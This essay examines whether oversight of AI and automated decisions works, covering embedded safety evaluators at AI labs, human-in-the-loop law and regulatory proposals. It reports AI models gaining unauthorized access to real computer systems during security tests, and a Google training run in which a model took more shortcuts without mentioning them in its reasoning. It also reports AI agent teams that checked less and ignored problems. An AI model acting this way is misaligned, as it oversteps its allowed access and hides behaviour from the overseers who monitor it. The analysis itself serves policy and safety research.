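In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR this access. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their reasoned conclusions.

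OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). All these assessors are there by invitation, unlike the government evaluators that a draft US bill would place inside AI companies. Two of the four groups have described their terms in detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

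| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Scoped access to training, tests and internal use |
| The company's control over publication | Narrow redactions but no veto | Redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only internally | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
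| What assessors can disclose about the limits | Whether redacted evidence mattered to their findings | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected their conclusions | How redactions affected their conclusions |

The last row is the most valuable part of these agreements because it lets readers tell a thorough review from a thin one, provided the assessors use their rights. Readers can't do this when a company can hide evidence and also hide that it has done so.

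Some of the other terms are harder to defend. Transluce is allowed to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about that model, even though a misaligned model could do harm inside a company before any release. The unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the executives, and the assessors can also take disputes there. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

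Assessors also face limits on speaking with staff and publishing what they learn. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that reviewers learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

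Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

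If Apollo is right, a report that finds no sign of sabotage in one part of one model's training will be weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general. The public knows about the dispute only because Apollo insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, Apollo might have published a short, reassuring report, and outsiders would not have known how little the report covered.

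An outside review can also help before the reviewers have read anything, because preparing the files can make a developer look again at its own work. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

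### Have reviews stopped anything?

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because of safety concerns raised by researchers. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026) compared coverage in 15 outlets and found that they agreed on these facts. This is the clearest recent case of a developer giving something up because of a safety review. One cancellation can't show how many other models should have been canceled, but it does show that OpenAI's reviews can change a release.

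Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But they did this after models had misbehaved. The changes described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise followed the unauthorized access to real systems, which the company attributed partly to a failure of its own operational security. Learning from incidents is useful, but it doesn't show that the reviews would have caught the problem beforehand.

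Other evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic's safety framework had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. There is a serious argument for this change, since a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But the change also removed a condition, set in advance, that would have obliged the company to stop. Anthropic can still delay a model, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it based its decision on evidence or convenience. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the change in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

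David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson was unusually well placed to know how the company used those reports, but his is one person's account. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's reply. Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, because a company can stop one model under pressure from its researchers and still have a weak review routine for everything else.

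Cotra doubts that outsiders can settle such disputes yet. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that someone could verify or refute, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An assessor can confirm that a company followed its procedure, but this shows little if nobody knows whether the procedure detects the danger. The result could be means–ends decoupling, in which people follow the rules faithfully without achieving the rules' purpose.

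### How a reviewed signal can lose its meaning

A review method that used to work can also stop working. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as passing an automated test without doing the task. The text is useful evidence as long as nothing in training rewards the model for making its reasoning look good.

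*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which this condition failed because a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have been mistaken for better behavior. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

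A reviewer who reads a model's reasoning sees only the shortcuts the model mentions. If a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them, but mentions only 40 after further training, the reviewer sees the number halve even though the model still takes 100. To tell whether the model is taking fewer shortcuts or mentioning a smaller share of them, she needs a way to detect shortcuts that doesn't depend on the reasoning. Google must have had one, because it reported how many shortcuts went unmentioned.

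Google gave the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to the tests that risk reports rely on. Cotra points out that when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on such tests. A developer can keep some tests out of training altogether, and reviewers can ask which ones.

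### AI systems as reviewers

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers increasingly have AI do part of the reviewing. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Anthropic then had Claude, its own AI model, review only the flagged transcripts, so Claude could not catch anything the first scan had missed.

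The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious, but four incidents are a small test. A search that missed 53% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Planting more examples of different kinds would give a better estimate of the share of incidents the search misses.

Claude also reviewed the argument about misalignment in the August risk report, and Anthropic included that review in the report. An AI reviewer may well find a gap in the reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider because the company trained it and it may share any hidden flaw in the model being assessed.

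Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily help. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them to others. Letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat or criticize one another did not reliably fix this. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team.

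Those results come from AI agents on particular tasks, and human organizations may respond differently. But Gaube and colleagues saw a similar risk when two people shared oversight of a hiring system. OpenAI has now divided its outside assessment among four groups with separate scopes, and each could do its own part well while assuming that another was covering the rest. OpenAI could reduce that risk by naming one person to keep a public list of the dangers that no assessor has examined.

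## What regulators can demand and check

OpenAI and Anthropic invited their outside assessors and can limit what those assessors see. A regulator can demand access, punish a refusal, and require a review that a company would rather not have. Many laws already require a person to oversee automated decisions, but few require anyone to show that the oversight works.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials can overrule the machine, and the remaining 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

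Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Some policies rely on explanations to help reviewers, but in several experiments explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong.

Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and then the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind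 the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, even though he had put the system's error rate at 96%.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. Allegheny County's call screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception, set aside many wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm would have alone. These cases show that oversight sometimes works, but they don't justify lawmakers in assuming that it always does.

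### Proof before use

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the algorithm's permitted role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgment. An agency could largely hand over a decision that follows fixed rules to a reliable algorithm, but it should not use an unreliable one for a decision that needs discretion.

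If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, then testing the officials who would use the system, and monitoring them after launch. The agency would have to publish its case and get approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

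Cost is an obvious objection to such experiments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) notes that they need specialists, their results may not hold in another workplace, and nobody knows how often to repeat them. A software update or a change of staff could make last year's result worthless. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but a ceremonial review can pass a checklist, and then no experiment would follow.

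The proposal also favors current practice. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail court did worse than the algorithm, and no law had required them to prove that their judgment worked. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping current practice, but an agency that can't afford the experiments will probably keep it. A fairer rule would require the agency to measure its staff's unaided decisions in the same experiment.

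An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for the act to require randomized trials of human oversight for every high-risk use. Under this plan, nobody could use a system in its existing form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The final act contains no such requirement.

### Why a nominal person can be worth hiring

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. A company that adds a human reviewer to the process can argue that the article no longer applies.

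Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and pays its reviewers €30 an hour. Ten minutes of real review per decision would cost €500,000 a year, while ten seconds of clicking would cost about €8,300. If both take the lender outside Article 22, the lender has a financial incentive to choose the clicking. An applicant may then be worse off than with no reviewer, because she loses the rights that come with an automated decision, including the right to have a person review it.

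According to Green, European guidance says that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator's 2020 guidance says that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. But some guidance also warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as automated. This gives companies an incentive to overrule sound outputs to look independent. If 10 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty and a company tells its reviewers to overrule 5%, even perfect reviewers would have to change at least 40 sound outputs.

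### How courts recognize real involvement

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA denied making a decision.

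Uber shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not established what qualified the staff to judge the cases, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side in person. In a parallel case, the court required the ride company Ola to explain its automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

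Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can define by regulation what does or doesn't qualify. The act also lets organizations automate more decisions openly, provided that they tell people, hear their objections and offer human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Allowing more automation weakens a safeguard, but it also gives companies less reason to hire someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

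| Test | What has to be shown | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| European guidance on Article 22 | The reviewer can change the decision and weighs all the relevant information | Her authority, her competence and the file she sees |
| SCHUFA ruling | The lender draws strongly on the score | How closely loan decisions follow scores |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | The staff's part is more than symbolic | Their qualifications, what they did, and whether drivers could respond |
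| UK act of 2025 | Human involvement is meaningful | The role of profiling, plus any criteria ministers add |

None of these tests requires a catch rate. That is defensible because the tests decide whether someone has certain rights, and a driver accused of fraud deserves a hearing even if such accusations are usually right. But passing one does not show that a company's reviewers catch errors. The SCHUFA test also has the usual weakness of approval rates, since a lender may follow a score closely just because it is good.

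### The EU AI Act's oversight articles

The AI Act goes further than Article 22 because it covers systems that only advise people. Its stricter rules apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit as examples.

*Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Article 26, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*,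 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

Most of these are duties to put reviewers in a position to succeed, which helps but was not enough in the heart-sound trial. The duty to be aware of automation bias is even weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard that duty would be to enforce and how unevenly the act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and users. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer attended a course, but in research that Green cites, the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

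Nobody has to comply with either article yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the act shortly before then. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in late June. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the amendments for only postponing the requirements.

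Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act, so the standards will largely determine what oversight means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

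The draft on human oversight appeared in August 2026, and the public could comment on it until October. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on overloaded overseers, situations where a person can't intervene in time, and testing for automation bias. The clause on testing could matter most. Langer and colleagues write that an auditor could check such a duty by ticking a box saying that the overseer knows about her tendency to trust the machine, or by watching overseers at work and counting the wrong outputs they stop. They warn that without concrete standards a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, similarly complains that nobody says how to carry out the duty or enforce it.

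### False assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists common mistaken assumptions about oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. These include the beliefs that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case, that explanations help people spot errors, and that a decision isn't automated if somebody supervises it.

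They also assume that an overseer with formal authority can use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia, staff who were supposed to check automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits had targets that rewarded them for issuing more demands.

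An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre suggests that regulators may not be able to rely on employees to correct a discriminatory system, since those employees may benefit from the discrimination. Of the experiment's 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

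The EDPS therefore wants the effort to start with employers. It says overseers need the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to disagree and suitable intentions, and outside auditors should check regularly that they have all four. The EDPS paper also recommends random sampling and planted test items like those used in airport scanners, and it describes Johann Laux's proposal that organizations publish the results of tests of their oversight.

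The paper's cases are well-known failures, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence of how often oversight fails. It reports that Spanish police followed a domestic violence tool's advice in 95% of cases, and rightly treats this as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of inattention. It also explicitly avoids interpreting the law, so an organization can ignore the paper.

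### Can anyone review a general-purpose AI case by case?

Most of these rules assume a system with one task, such as scoring loan applicants. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that case-by-case review makes sense for such a system but is unsuited to many uses of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. In policing, which they study, an officer who receives a risk score can add what she knows about the person without redoing the calculation. But an officer who receives a summary of a long case file has to read the file to find out whether the summary omits something important, and that is the work the summary was supposed to save. They conclude that an organization can't have both the full savings of automation and meaningful human review of the same work.

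Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to summarize a file, while an AI takes 1 minute and checking its summary against the file takes 50. Full checking then saves the officer only 9 minutes. Just reading the summary takes 5 minutes and saves 54, but she can't see what is missing. A police force could have officers fully check a random tenth of the summaries and only read the rest. This would save an average of 49.5 minutes per file and let the force estimate how often summaries leave out something important, but it would not correct omissions in the other nine-tenths.

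A police force can use random checks to decide whether to keep using the AI, but these checks can't protect every suspect or victim. Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. If each statement in a summary links to a page of the file, an officer can quickly confirm that the statements are true, although omissions remain hard to find. Relins and Birks call human review of such work "incoherent", which is too strong for some tasks and about right for others. Their paper presents an argument and does not test any officers.

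Relins and Birks make a point about stakes that is harder for regulators to answer. An incident summary can look like office work, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether a child needs protection. A law that requires oversight only for listed high-risk uses can miss that summary. Relins and Birks want police to prefer narrow tools where these can do the job, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are ways to test it on particular police tasks. A pause would protect people from untested summaries but delay any savings, and police would still have to run trials under realistic conditions to end it.

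### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool is being used. The auditor compares how often the tool favors candidates from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, although it may still be liable under discrimination law.

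For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore avoid publishing anything by saying that its recruiters make the decisions. Article 22 creates the same incentive to involve a person in name only.

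The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them.

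The law produced some public information that would not otherwise exist, and a few employers may have dropped a biased tool rather than publish an audit of it. But job seekers rarely know that a tool has rejected them, so a regulator that waits for complaints will receive few. The city could have required every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses such a tool and to keep the records behind its answer. Inspectors could then have used those records to find false statements.

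### What a regulator could require instead

A regulator that wants to know whether reviews work could choose among several requirements that produce evidence.

| Requirement | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine's original output with the final decision | What reviewers changed | Whether the changes were right |
| Measure the catch rate with planted errors | Whether reviewers stop familiar faults | New kinds of faults |
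| Have outsiders recheck a random sample | Faults that reviewers approved and wrong overrides | Very rare faults |
| Give inspectors access to staff, files and systems | Whether reviewers have time, information and freedom to disagree | The catch rate, unless inspectors also run tests |
| Set an end date for reviews with no demonstrated effect | Whether anyone can defend the review with evidence | Benefits that are hard to measure |

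Keeping the original outputs should come first because it takes little effort and most of the other checks depend on it. The drug company could not find its pointless step without those outputs. The AI Act already requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and a draft standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026. Six months is enough for a sales forecast but not for a loan, because a borrower may take years to default. The regulator should base the retention period on how long errors take to appear.

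Planted errors and random rechecks measure different things, so a regulator could use both for the most consequential systems. The company should not choose the sample. If an inspector draws 300 case numbers from the log after the decisions are final, nobody can prepare those files in advance. The sample should include decisions that reviewers changed, because otherwise a company could score well by rejecting everything doubtful.

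The end date is the most unusual of these requirements and the easiest to get wrong. Some reviews guard against rare disasters or serve purposes other than catching errors, so the regulator shouldn't forbid a review that misses its deadline, but it could stop the company from counting that review as a safeguard. A lender whose reviewers catch nothing could keep them, but it would have to justify its scoring system as if no one reviewed its decisions. If the system is too unreliable for that, the lender would have to repair the review, improve the system or stop using it. This puts pressure on the people who chose the system, as Green wants.

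The main US proposals of late 2026 concern the most advanced AI models rather than everyday decisions about loans or jobs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend on what the evaluations find and whether officials act on the findings. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Green's demand for proof before use, because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

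The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the government the most access by placing its evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, so companies would have a reason to want reviews that catch faults. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Approval and access are valuable, but neither guarantees that the officials' tests can detect a dangerous model.

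### The cost to small firms

A test of reviewers costs about the same whether a firm makes many decisions or few. If a test costs $20,000, a lender with 100,000 applications a year pays 20 cents per application, while a lender with 500 pays $40. A small firm may also have too few cases for a meaningful result. For example, an employer that fills ten jobs a year can't hide 60 false applications among the real ones. Langer and colleagues also worry that legal uncertainty could keep small businesses without a compliance department from using AI at all.

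Suppliers could do much of this testing. If 200 small employers use the same program to sort CVs, its supplier could plant three wrong ratings with each, 600 in all. If recruiters caught 240, the catch rate would be 40%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Three ratings are too few to reveal much about any single employer, but the combined rate would show whether the program's screens and warnings help typical recruiters notice mistakes. Article 14 already makes providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee, so this testing would fit their existing duties. But suppliers benefit from a flattering result, so a regulator would need to choose the errors or repeat some of the tests.

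Regulators could still require small firms to keep the outputs of their automated systems, which costs little. Exempting small firms from everything would be a mistake, because an applicant rejected by a small employer is no better off than one rejected by a large employer. Regulators could base their demands on how much harm a decision can do and how many people it affects, as well as on the firm's size.

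### Inspecting the inspectors

Inspection can also become a ritual, through the legal endogeneity that Edelman described. Inspectors with too many files may prefer requirements they can tick off, and companies then produce documents that meet those requirements. A company that has to report how often its reviewers catch planted errors will be tempted to plant easy ones, and an inspector who lacks the time to look at the errors will see only a high catch rate.

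A separate body can check a regulator's inspections by repeating some of them and comparing the results, as the Comptroller's auditors did in New York. The auditors also tested the city's complaint system, much as planted errors test a reviewer, by phoning its 311 hotline with questions about automated hiring tools. About three-quarters of their calls were misrouted. A legislature could require both checks every year and have the results published, including how many known violations the inspectors missed.

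Laux's proposal, as the EDPS describes it, adds limited terms for overseers, so that auditors don't grow too close to the companies they examine. Rotation puts new inspectors at a disadvantage, because they need time to understand a complicated system that the company already knows well. Staggered terms would help, since an experienced inspector could always work beside a new one. The legislature would also have to give the second body access to the original files. If that body reads only the first inspector's reports, it can find gaps in the paperwork but not the violations the inspector overlooked.
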